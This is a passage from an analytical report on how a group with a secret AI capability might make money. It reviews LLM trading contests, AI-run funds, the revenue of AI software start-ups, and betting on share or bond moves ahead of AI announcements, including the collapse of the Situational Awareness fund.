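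One reason for the losses was that the agents did not borrow less when markets were riskier. Their median leverage was 5 in both the calmest and the most volatile markets, although volatility was 5.7 times as high in the latter. Under the Kelly formula, leverage in the most volatile markets would be about 1/32 of that in the calmest for the same expected return. The users' settings largely determined how much the agents borrowed, and the layout of the screen affected what they bought. The screen listed the three coins that had risen most, and agents picked the third 1.75 times as often as they would have if it had ranked just too low to be listed. The losses therefore reflect the software around the model as well as the model itself.

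The agents also kept almost none of their unrealized gains. Of 6,400 closed positions, 43% showed a gain of at least 3% at some point within 24 hours, but nearly half of those closed at a loss and only 13% kept half of their best gain. A peak is obvious only afterwards, and volatile coins often rise 3% in a day whoever buys them, so these figures don't show that better-timed sales would have made the agents rich. Barton and colleagues tried 16 mechanical rules for closing positions. Closing at a 2% loss or a 4% gain improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points, mostly by preventing very large losses, but none of the rules turned a profit.

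A better model might not have helped. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 saved situations with three models, including Claude Fable 5, and measured how far each decision fell short of the best available result. The average shortfalls ranged from 2.633% to 2.644%, too close to tell the models apart, although Fable 5 cost about 25 times as much to run as one of the Qwen models. When the models had to choose a trade, their choices ranked between the 49th and 51st percentiles, about the same as chance. The models tied because none of them could pick better trades than chance, which doesn't rule out that a much stronger model could.

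### Alpha Arena

Alpha Arena is a series of contests in which the start-up Nof1 gives language models real money and publishes their trades. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* gives the aim as testing whether a model can trade systematically with minimal guidance. In the first season, six models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency derivatives on Hyperliquid for 17 days from 18 October 2025. They had data on prices and orders but no news, and could use up to 20 times leverage.

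Two accounts of the final results agree on the winners but differ on the losers. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives balances from Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, and Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) gives percentages.

| Model | Final balance (ForkLog) | Return (Sina) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | +4.9% |
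| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −30.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −56.7% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −45.3% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −62.7% |

On either set of figures, the six models together lost between 28% and 30% of their money in under three weeks.

Halfway through the contest, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money, but the market then turned and erased most of the gains. *Zero alpha* (Ross 2025) simulated traders who bought and sold the same coins at random, with similar leverage, and found that about one in ten did as well as the best model had halfway through. If six such traders competed independently, at least one would do that well in 47% of contests.

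The next season, 1.5, ran for two weeks from 20 November 2025. Eight models traded tokens that track American technology shares in four contests with different rules. Each model had $10,000 per contest, for a total of $320,000 across all models and contests. One contest imposed strict limits on losses, another allowed maximum leverage, and a third showed the models how their rivals were doing. Six of the 32 results were profitable, and the combined portfolio lost about a third of its value, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 12.1% across all four contests and 34.6% in the one where it could see how its rivals were doing. It made 158 trades in that contest, while Qwen, with the same instructions, made 1,418.

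Sina reported that Alpha Arena's Season 2 had still not begun in late November 2026, so the contest has not yet tested the latest models. Other contests have had similar results. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 of them and found that the median model made money in only two, though every contest had at least one profitable model that someone selling a trading bot could advertise.

### Funds that let machines decide

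Hedge funds were using algorithms to trade long before ChatGPT. By 2021, the data firm Eurekahedge had an index of 16 hedge funds that had largely handed trading decisions to algorithms, according to Fortune (2021). Fortune also reported that they tended to struggle with unusual events such as the Brexit vote.

The best-known recent example is a fund from AIA Labs, part of the American hedge fund firm Bridgewater. The fund bases its decisions mainly on machine learning. Bridgewater tested the strategy with about $100 million before launching the fund in 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Kumar (2026) reported in *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw among top hedge fund gainers of 2025* that the fund had raised more than $5 billion by the end of 2025 and gained 11% that year, while Bridgewater's older Pure Alpha II fund gained 34%. This gap doesn't show that people trade better than the AI, because 2025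 was Pure Alpha II's best year ever and it had averaged less than 3% a year from 2012 to 2024. Outsiders also can't calculate the AIA fund's Sharpe ratio, because they don't have its volatility.

High-Flyer, the Chinese firm whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, also started the AI company DeepSeek, earned an average return of 56.6% across its funds in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder Liang's funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026). The funds only bet on shares rising, so much of that gain came from the market's overall rise. Chinese quantitative funds of the same type averaged 35%, about 22 percentage points less. That is a very large lead for a firm managing more than 70 billion yuan (around $10 billion), though a single year's lead may owe a lot to luck or to the firm's investment style.

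High-Flyer's 2025 return is some evidence that trading can pay for AI. Liang has said that High-Flyer's research budget funded DeepSeek, and an investment manager quoted by Bloomberg estimated that High-Flyer's fees for 2025 could exceed $700 million, though the firm took years to build the business and client money behind those fees. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025) reported that High-Flyer uses AI to predict market trends, but it was doing so before DeepSeek existed, so its 2025 return is not evidence that DeepSeek's language models can trade.

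None of these returns is an audited figure that the public can check:

| Record | Result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| DX Terminal Pro | Median account lost 51% | The operator's analysis of its own and blockchain records |
| Alpha Arena | Lost 28–30%, then about a third | The organiser, with the first season's trades on a public blockchain |
| Bridgewater's AIA fund, 2025 | Gained 11% | An unnamed person quoted in the press |
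| High-Flyer, 2025 | Gained 56.6% | A consultancy, from data that managers chose to share |

An auditor checks the AIA fund's accounts every year, according to *Bridgewater Aia Labs Macro Trading Company, LP*, a profile compiled from regulatory filings, but the profile gives no returns. A second press report, from Hedgeweek, put the fund's 2025 gain at 11.9%. This differs slightly from the figure in the first press report, possibly only because one of them was an early estimate.

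Marketing claims are weaker evidence than any of these. Intelligent Alpha, a firm with a fund driven by language models, reported that in its own test ChatGPT predicted the direction of company earnings correctly 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025. Most large American companies beat analysts' forecasts in a normal quarter, so a model that always guessed "up" might have scored about as well.

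### What trading firms use language models for

Most firms use language models to help their staff and leave the trading decisions to people or older algorithms. ThinkAdvisor describes quantitative firms that use the models to read news and hedge funds that use them to draft memos. The trading firm Optiver gave several models the exams it sets for interns and junior traders. Moontower's *AI Traders* reports that the models did well at trading theory, working out fair prices and recognising risks, but struggled to update their beliefs quickly and to reason through several steps.

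People in the industry disagree about whether a better model alone would close the gap. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, argued in *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* (2026) that public trading bots leave out most of what a quantitative fund does. Such a fund searches for signals, combines them into a portfolio and estimates the cost of each trade, and a person can spend a whole career on any of these jobs. Many of the practical techniques have never been published, so a coding model can't look them up. Robot Wealth's *Brave New Backtest* adds that online trading advice mostly teaches people to find patterns in old prices, and rarely to ask who would lose money to them and why.

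Azhang also thinks that a model needs sophisticated software and data around it to have any chance, though his company plans to sell such software. Metaculus, which runs forecasting contests, surveyed 39 developers after its autumn 2025 tournament for bots and similarly concluded that, when everyone uses the best models, the surrounding software makes much more difference. But this applies less to the holder of a secret capability, whose model would be better than everyone else's.

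Izydorczyk thinks newcomers have an opening because AI agents might reproduce a fund's entire process, and established quantitative funds will be slow to abandon methods that took them years to develop. Doug Clinton, who runs Intelligent Alpha, has found that models tend to improve at forecasting earnings with each release.

A strong enough model could probably write most of a trading firm's software within weeks, and it might work out some of the unpublished techniques. But it couldn't produce an established firm's private trading records or the capital to trade on what it found. A small group may therefore do best in markets where public information is enough and big firms have little advantage, although those markets can usually absorb less money.

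### Good forecasts and small profits

AI has come much further in forecasting contests than in trading contests. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reported that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. In a separate comparison on questions from May to August, a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* treats as a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025, so a private model a year ahead of the public ones might forecast much better than any professional.

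The AI's owner would still have to beat the market price, which already reflects the bets of good forecasters. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and trades at 70 cents. A forecaster who correctly puts the chance at 70% can expect no profit from buying it. One who knows the true chance is 72% earns an average of 2 cents per contract by buying at 70 cents. If the cheapest seller wants 71 cents, the average profit falls to 1 cent, and the forecaster would need about 8,000 independent bets like this to clearly distinguish the edge from luck. Money staked on an event months away also can't be used for other bets in the meantime.

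A model could win every forecasting contest and still earn its owner less than a mediocre hedge fund earns in fees. Many contest questions, such as whether two governments will sign a treaty by June, have no obvious asset to trade or only a tiny market. With shares, the forecaster also has to predict how the price will react to the event, since a share can fall after good results.

### What silence hides

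Public trading records can leave out failures. Fund rankings cover only managers who share their data, and a fund with a terrible year has little reason to do so. In China, fewer managers shared data in 2025 after regulators tightened disclosure rules. Alpha Arena is useful despite its short seasons because it announces every entrant before a contest starts, so it can't easily hide the losers.

A successful private trader has even less reason to publish. Izydorczyk expects that when language models start to trade profitably, "you will not hear about it for a while", because trading pays better than online fame. His argument doesn't show that anyone has succeeded, since it would be just as plausible if nobody had. But it does limit how much the public can infer from a lack of reports. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a profitable secret trader exists, and that such a trader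 would have had a 5% chance of becoming known by now. Hearing nothing should lower that person's estimate only to about 49%.

High-Flyer stopped taking outside money a few years ago but still appears in the rankings because it runs funds for its existing clients. A group that traded only its own money would not appear in them.

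## Revenue and headcount of software companies built on AI

Software sales can grow much faster than contract work because a company can sell the same program to thousands of customers, while a contractor has to do each client's job separately. A few small companies built on AI have grown very fast. But most new software gets hardly any users, and even the fastest-growing companies collected much less money in their first six months than their announced figures suggest.

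### The fastest companies

Lovable, a Swedish company whose product builds an app from a written description, launched in November 2024. *The Keys to AI-Native Software Company Hypergrowth* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that Lovable had 45 staff and annualised revenue of $100 million in July 2025. By March 2026 it had 146 staff and annualised revenue of more than $400 million.

Anysphere released Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, in March 2023 and had about 700 staff by mid-2026. *AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, by 鲍, puts Cursor's annualised revenue at that time at $2.7 billion, while Amplifying (2026), which tracks AI coding tools, repeats a Forbes figure of $4 billion. Revenue had roughly doubled in three months, so the lower figure may be older.

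The table also includes three companies that grew with little or no outside money. Midjourney's figures come from press reports, and Gamma's and Base44's come from the companies themselves.

| Company and product | Date | Months since launch | Staff | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base44, app builder | May 2025 | About 5 | Up to 8 | $189,000 profit that month |
| Lovable, app builder | July 2025 | 8 | 45 | $100 million annualised |
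| Lovable | March 2026 | 16 | 146 | Over $400 million annualised |
| Midjourney, image generator | End of 2023 | 17 | About 40 | About $200 million for the year |
| Gamma, presentation maker | November 2025 | 32 (AI version) | About 50 | $100 million annualised |
| Cursor, code editor | June 2026 | 39 | About 700 | $2.7–4 billion annualised |

Of these companies, Base44 most resembles a small group working on its own. Maor Shlomo, an Israeli programmer, built it largely alone on top of public AI models. In June 2025 the website company Wix bought it for about $80 million, or 35 years of profit at May's rate. Shlomo made far more from selling the company than from its customers. A group with a secret capability might not be able to do the same, because a buyer would want to inspect the business first and the group might not allow it.

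Midjourney trained its own image model and sold subscriptions to it. Its founder, David Holz, said the company was already profitable within weeks of opening to the public in July 2022.

### Most companies are much slower

Cursor took 12 months to reach its first $1 million in annualised revenue, according to 鲍. That is about normal even for successful companies. In 2024, the payments company Stripe looked at the 100 highest-earning AI companies among its customers and found that the median one took 11.5 months from its first sale to reach the same level. A group with a six-month lead and ordinary luck would therefore lose its lead before its software was earning $1 million a year.

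Stripe's figure covers only successful companies, and app store data give a better idea of how the rest do. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that the share of new apps in Apple's store with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. An app with so few ratings is unlikely to be earning much, although many people use apps without rating them.

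### What annualised revenue leaves out

Lovable had billed far less than $100 million by July 2025. If its monthly sales rose in a straight line from zero over the eight months, it billed about $33 million in total, including about $19 million in the first six months. The true six-month figure is probably lower, because sales of new products tend to start slowly and then speed up. Lovable, one of the fastest-growing software companies ever, therefore took in roughly as much in six months, before costs, as the trader with $10 million might make in six good months.

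The Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* cites an estimate that companies across the industry booked $110 billion of revenue from generative AI over 12 months, while the annualised figure at the end of that period was $175 billion.

Model costs take much of what remains. The Business Engineer puts them at about $60 of every $100 that a customer pays Cursor. Roughly half of that $60 goes to the cloud companies whose computers run the models. At $60 per $100, $19 million in sales leaves about $7.5 million for salaries and everything else. A group that ran its own model might pay only the $30 for computing and keep about $13 million. Even these figures may be too favourable, since 鲍 describes Cursor's gross margin as persistently negative, meaning its direct costs exceeded its sales.

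Customers can also leave. If 10% of subscribers cancel each month and nobody replaces them, only 28% remain after a year, and a company that started with $100 million of annualised revenue collects about $60 million over that year. This is a danger for coding tools because a programmer can switch to another one in an afternoon. When Anthropic released its coding tool, Claude Code, many Cursor users announced online that they were cancelling their subscriptions.

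### OpenAI and Anthropic as the upper limit

The writer Benjamin Todd counted $100 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026. Other counts are a little higher. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye) put OpenAI at over $40 billion and Anthropic at a reported $65 billion by the end of July. Axios (2026) gave a total of about $120 billion, about 60% of it from Anthropic.

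Anthropic's share can be checked because the company had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $17 billion in the third, or about $46 billion and $68 billion annualised. The first figure is close to the $47 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic announced in late spring, according to the technology analyst Evans (2026). The second is consistent with the $65 billion reported for July, but suggests that the $72 billion implied by Axios is slightly high.

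Anthropic's method is also reasonable. For customers who pay by usage, it multiplies the last 28 days of sales by 13, and it adds 12 times its monthly subscription income, according to a Reuters Breakingviews column quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). But adding the two labs' figures together mixes two kinds of accounting. Evans notes that Anthropic counts revenue before paying the cloud partners that help sell its models, while OpenAI counts it afterwards. Anthropic's figure would be lower under OpenAI's method.

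In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's actual revenue was $16.3 billion, a quarter of July's annualised figure. Computing and infrastructure took $8.9 billion of that, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Cash flow for the half-year was $3.9 billion, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out. (The company also reported a loss of about $80 billion, but this came from revaluing notes that investors could convert into shares.)

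Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. It attributed the loss mainly to computing power bought on short-term contracts, which cost it significantly more than multi-year deals. A group with a six-month lead would probably have to pay the higher prices too, since it would have little time to negotiate long contracts and few suppliers would offer them to a newcomer. Anthropic, by contrast, has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

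The labs' revenue therefore shows how much customers will pay for very capable AI when they can buy it openly from companies with a lot of computing power. A sole owner could charge more per customer, because competition lowers the labs' prices. Anthropic says that price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the quarter before. But a group that hid its model could not advertise the capability that the labs' customers pay for.

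### Writing code is no longer the main limit

A model that writes excellent software may not solve a new company's biggest problem. Demirer and colleagues studied the extent to which faster coding leads to more finished software, using records of more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They compared programmers who started using AI tools with similar programmers who had been equally active a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

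| Stage | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases, the versions that users can install, rose by only 30%. The programmers chose when to adopt AI, so some of the increase may reflect busy periods. Programmers who adopted Docker, an ordinary tool for packaging software, also made 23% more commits. However, busy periods would not explain why releases rose so much less than commits.

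Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model in which each stage combines work from the previous stage with human effort. With the values that best fit the autocomplete data, a stage's output relative to its old level is:

(0.75/x³ + 0.25/h³)^(−1/3)

Here x is how many times more work arrives from the previous stage, and h is how many times more effort people put in. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. If people put in the same effort as before (h = 1), the next stage produces 1.54 times as much, and after five stages, releases rise by 9%, compared with a measured rise of 10%. If AI wrote an unlimited amount of code while people did everything else at their old pace, the first fraction would disappear at the next stage. That stage would produce only 1.59 times as much, and releases would still rise by less than 10%.

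Agents already do better than this because they also help with the later stages. Those that work alongside programmers raised releases by 20%. Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI can remove such bottlenecks if they don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. A secret model that could test, review and publish software by itself might remove nearly all of them. Today's public models are probably closer to doing this than the tools in the study, which only covers coding up to early 2026.

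The group would then have to find customers. Developers released 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps a month before spring 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed about the same. Downloads of new Android apps were also flat, and downloads of new Chrome extensions fell.

Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations that they can't distinguish with their data. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have too little time and attention to discover them. A better model would help with the first problem by making better apps, but it would help much less with the second. It could write persuasive adverts and look for neglected types of customer, but the group would still have to pay to show people the adverts.

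The app-store data exclude software sold to businesses. Business software may be a better market for a very capable model, because one large customer can be worth more than thousands of phone users. But businesses want to know who will maintain the programs they depend on, and a newcomer would face many of the same security checks and slow purchasing decisions as in contract work.

### What a product reveals

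An ordinary finished program reveals much less about the model that wrote it than direct access to the model would. A rival that buys an accounting program can copy its features and may be able to reverse-engineer it, but can't use it to ask the model new questions. With direct access, the rival could test the model on thousands of hard problems and train its own model on the answers.

Products such as Lovable and Cursor call a model whenever a customer makes a request. If such a product ran on a secret model, a rival could open an account and collect the model's answers, at least for the kinds of task the product allows. Making the model more useful to customers would also let rivals learn more about it. These products tend to earn the most because customers keep paying for new work.

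Coding tools can leave public traces too. Amplifying counted 614,000 pull requests opened by Cursor's background agents, though it could not identify work done in the editor, which appears under the programmer's own name. Demirer and colleagues found Claude Code's signature on more than 5% of all public commits by early 2026. Rivals can use such counts to judge how widely a tool is used and help estimate its sales, but not to judge how good an unreleased model is.

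App stores and payment companies know more about the business than about the technology. Apple reviews each app before publishing it and knows who the publisher is and how much the app earns. Anyone can see the number of ratings, and research firms sell estimates of downloads and revenue to competitors. A payment company sees sales and refunds every day and has to check who owns the business. If a new seller's sales suddenly jump, the payment company may hold back some of the money to cover possible refunds, so rapid growth can attract attention and delay the cash.

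None of these companies can tell from sales alone how a program was written. High sales per employee are also less suspicious now. Lovable, using models that anyone could buy, had annualised revenue of $2.74 million per employee in March 2026, so a team of seven with $19 million in sales would look like another successful start-up. The team would look more suspicious if it released polished programs for accountants, architects and hospitals within a few weeks of each other, because each field normally takes months to understand.

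A company that rents its model exposes its business to the supplier. Cursor reportedly provided 40 to 50% of Anthropic's revenue in its early days, so Anthropic could see how much programmers would pay for AI. According to 鲍, Anthropic's executives privately assured Cursor that Claude Code was mainly a research project. But by February 2026, Claude Code's annualised revenue was $2.5 billion, about $500 million more than Cursor's. A group with its own model would not have to share this information with a rival lab unless it rented its computers from one.

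## Trading on advance knowledge of AI progress

A group can profit from a secret capability without selling anything its model produces. If some companies will gain and others will lose when the capability becomes public, the group can bet on their shares beforehand. It needs a good idea of how investors will react, but it doesn't need a model that is good at forecasting prices.

### The bet Eli Whitney could have made

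Eli Whitney patented the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from its seeds, in 1794. He and his partners then spent years trying to stop people from copying it, with little success. The economist Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, pointed out that Whitney could also have got rich by betting on the gin's effects before anyone else knew about it. The gin was likely to change the price of cotton, the value of land that could grow it and the prospects of firms that stored and shipped it.

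Hirshleifer illustrated the idea with a market in claims on next year's corn. A trader has wealth worth 200 units of corn. Claims that pay one unit if a particular event happens cost 0.3 each. If the trader alone learns that the event will happen, the trader does best by spending all 200 on these claims. When the news becomes public, their price rises to 0.5 and the trader's wealth to 333.

After buying the claims, the trader has a strong incentive to publicise the news. This is a problem for a group that wants to keep its capability secret, because a bet against a software company pays little until other investors see the threat. The bet therefore suits the end of the lead window, when the group is about to release its model or expects a rival to release one. Until then, the group could earn money in other ways.

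Hirshleifer also saw limits to such bets. An inventor may have little money to bet with, and will struggle to sell the information to someone richer, since anyone can claim to have it. Other events can also move the price, so even Whitney could not be sure that cotton would get cheaper. The size of the price changes need not match the importance of the invention. A small improvement in locomotives could lead planners to move a railway line, drastically changing the value of land along both routes.

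### Nvidia, IBM and bitcoin

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, which took about $590 billion off the company's value. Investors were worried that R1, a cheap and capable model from DeepSeek, would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips.

A group that knew on the previous Tuesday that this fall was coming could have sold Nvidia short, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later at a lower price. Monday's closing price was $118, 18% below the average of about $144 from Tuesday to Friday. American rules generally require a short seller to put up half the value of the position, so a group with $10 million could have sold $20 million of shares.

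A richer group could have sold far more. About 200 million Nvidia shares, worth roughly $29 billion, traded on a normal day. Selling 10% of that volume each day for four days would have built a position of $11.5 billion, equal to 40% of one day's trading. With a daily volatility of 3%, the square-root law gives a market impact of 3% × √0.4, or 1.9%. The table includes this cost twice, once for selling and once for buying back.

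| | Small group | Rich group |
|---|---|---|
| Own money | $10 million | $5.8 billion |
| Short position | $20 million | $11.5 billion |
| Market impact, each way | Less than 0.1% | 1.9% |
| Profit | $3.6 million | $1.6 billion |

Either group would have earned around 30% or more on its own money in less than a week. The small group's $3.6 million is more than the $2 million that the trader in the earlier example could expect from six months of skilful trading.

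But the calculation assumes that the group knew the date of the fall, which would have been much harder to predict than DeepSeek's progress. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, a week before Nvidia's shares fell. Someone who shorted the shares at the last close before the release would have been down about 7% by 23 January, and a trader with 15 times leverage would have lost their whole stake before the fall. The shares later recovered and reached a new record within five months.

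The investor Bill Ackman wondered publicly whether High-Flyer, the trading firm of DeepSeek's founder, had bet against Nvidia. No evidence has emerged that it did. Such a bet would have been a modern version of Whitney's opportunity, although DeepSeek's staff could hardly have known that investors would take a week to react.

IBM's fall was easier to time, at least for someone inside Anthropic. The shares lost about 13% on 23 February 2026, after Anthropic published its post about COBOL. Language models had been able to work with COBOL for some time, so investors were reacting much more to the announcement than to a new ability. A trader would therefore have gained more from knowing the publication date than from knowing what the model could do.

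A bet against IBM would also have had to be much smaller. Around $1.3 billion of its shares traded on a normal day, so short selling 10% of the volume for four days would have built a position of about $500 million. With a daily volatility of 2%, the profit would have been around $50 million, compared with $1.6 billion for Nvidia.

The example closest to a secret capability comes from bitcoin. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), even though the labs had named no algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Bitcoin depends on cryptography to establish ownership, so anyone who knew of the announcement could have guessed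 which way the price would move. They could also have traded on the news at once, because 5 December was a Saturday and bitcoin trades at weekends.

These examples probably make such bets look too easy, because people forget the many announcements that did not move prices. A fair test would list every major AI announcement in advance and record what happened to the companies each one seemed likely to affect.

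### How much AI company employees know

Working at an AI company gives a person less advance knowledge than outsiders might assume. In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay from the safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders's median guess was that staff are 2.5 months ahead of what well-connected outsiders know. Some company staff they asked gave similar answers, but this was not a proper survey.

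Advance knowledge of AI progress used to give traders a greater advantage. OpenAI, for example, kept the reasoning abilities behind its o1 model secret for about ten months. Competition now pushes companies to release models soon after testing them. Employees also learn mainly about their own company, and they know only part of what its chief executive knows. DeepSeek's V3 model, the predecessor of R1, surprised staff at American labs too.

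Buck and Anders were estimating how useful information is for making AI safe, and its value for trading could be quite different. Launch dates and prices have little to do with safety but matter to investors, which suggests that 2.5 months is too low for trading. On the other hand, most of what employees learn would not move any share price, and they can misjudge what will. Even the people who built ChatGPT did not expect the public's reaction to it.

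A group with a secret capability would have a larger information advantage over outsiders than a typical employee has now, because no rumours of it would get out. Buck and Anders expect the gap between what insiders and outsiders know to widen if one company pulls well ahead, for instance because its AI is speeding up its research. That company would be under less pressure to release its models and could use them internally for longer.

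### Betting on AI through bonds

A group that expects AI to transform the economy, but can't tell which companies will benefit, could bet on interest rates instead. Economists often describe the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, with a simple formula:

r = ρ + γ·g

Here g is the expected yearly growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money becomes less useful to people as they get richer. ρ measures their impatience, including the chance that they won't live to enjoy their savings. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and g is 2%, the rate is 3%. If people come to expect 10% growth, the rate rises to 11%, because people who expect to be much richer soon want to borrow now and have little reason to save. Fear that AI will kill everyone also raises the rate, by raising ρ.

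Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2024). They compared the yields of inflation-linked bonds with growth forecasts across many countries and found that real rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth. They concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI soon, because long-term real rates were lower than their theory would predict if investors did.

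If investors are wrong about this, someone who knows better can profit by shorting long-term government bonds. A bond that makes a single payment in 30 years loses about a quarter of its value when its yield rises by one percentage point. The US government bond market is also one of the few that could absorb a bet of tens of billions of dollars. But the bet pays only when other investors change their minds, which may not happen before the group loses its lead, and the profit will be of little use if they change their minds because they expect extinction.

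*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) examines American bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If a release had made investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction, long-term yields should have risen. Instead, they fell on average and stayed lower for weeks, for ordinary government bonds, inflation-linked ones and corporate bonds.

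In Andrews and Farboodi's model, falling yields mean that investors have either lowered their forecasts of consumption growth or come to think that both extinction and extreme abundance are less likely. Greater uncertainty about growth could also lower yields by making people save more, but Andrews and Farboodi found that this did not explain the results.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Chow and colleagues studied what the level of interest rates implies about investors' expectations, while Andrews and Farboodi measured how rates changed after model releases. Investors could have expected little from AI and still been disappointed by particular models. The sample of releases is also small, and news about inflation or central banks can easily outweigh a release's effect on rates. Still, a trader who had shorted long-term bonds before each of these releases would have lost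 money on average, so knowing that a strong model is about to come out is evidently not enough to predict how bond prices will move.

### Situational Awareness

The biggest known bet on AI progress relied on a published argument. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, released a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*. *Situational Awareness* predicted that AI would improve much faster than most people expected and that this would require enormous spending on chips, data centres and electricity. The next month he launched a hedge fund of the same name with about $225 million.

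The fund bought shares in companies that supply the AI industry, such as the memory-chip maker SK Hynix and the data-centre company CoreWeave. *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, 2026) reports that it also invested in electricity suppliers and bitcoin miners. The fund bet against software companies, which Aschenbrenner expected AI to displace, and bought a stake in Anthropic. Anyone who had read the essay could have made similar bets on the publicly traded companies.

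The fund did very well for a while, gaining 439% after fees in the first half of 2026. The Financial Times reported this figure, and The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* repeats it. At its peak, the fund had only eight employees, four of whom worked on investments.

Reports disagree about how big the fund became. *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, put its assets at well over $20 billion. CNBC called it a $24 billion fund on 30 July, but a day later the channel's *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) reported that it had fallen from $45 billion to around $10 billion. The fund lost 67% in July, so if it ended the month with $10 billion and investors withdrew no money, it should have started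 with about $30 billion. The $45 billion may therefore include shares bought with borrowed money.

The collapse took a few weeks. Investors began to doubt that the spending on AI would pay off, and four of the fund's largest holdings (Nebius, Sandisk, Micron and CoreWeave) each fell by more than 35% during July, according to *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* (Faber, 2026). The fund had also bet against software shares, which rose. Its banks demanded more collateral, and it had to sell shares to raise the cash, which pushed their prices down further. Rival traders had worked out what the fund owned and shorted those shares because they expected it to be forced to sell, according to *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026), which cites the Journal's reporting. In a letter to investors, Aschenbrenner compared the process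 to a bank run.

Before the market opened on 30 July, the hedge fund firm Citadel bought most of the fund's listed shares at more than 10% below their market price. The Financial Times put the sale at about $16 billion, according to 李's *AI“神童”折戟华尔街*, so the discount cost the fund over $1.6 billion. Citadel bought only the shares that the fund had financed with borrowed money. Shares in the fund's portfolio rose that day after news of the sale. IBTimes' *Citadel Bought Assets From Collapsed Situational Awareness At a Discount* (2026) reports that Citadel's main fund gained 5.9% in July, its best month in years.

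Aschenbrenner's predictions about the technology had largely come true, and companies were still building data centres. The fund failed because of its leverage, which Son reports was as high as 400%. A fund with positions worth four times its own money loses all of that money if the positions fall by 25%.

| Positions relative to own money | Result of a 35% fall |
|---|---|
| Equal | Loses 35% |
| 2 times | Loses 70% |
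| 3 times or more | Loses everything |

The fund's actual loss of 67% is close to the second row. The fund probably survived because it held private stakes that banks could not force it to sell immediately, and because it reduced its positions as prices fell. Even investing twice its own money would have been too much for such volatile and similar shares. The Kelly leverage for Brown's portfolio of AI shares was only 1.6, even with a very generous assumed edge.

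NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions*, a syndicated news report, says that some banks offered to lend the fund four to five times its capital. Barclays turned it away because so much of its money was in one industry. A group with a secret capability might get similar offers after a run of large profits, and would probably be most tempted to accept them when it was surest of its predictions.

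The fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September, according to an investor letter seen by the Journal and described in Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026). At those returns, $100 invested on 1 January grew to $539 by the end of June and fell to $189 by the end of September, while $100 invested on 1 July fell to $35.

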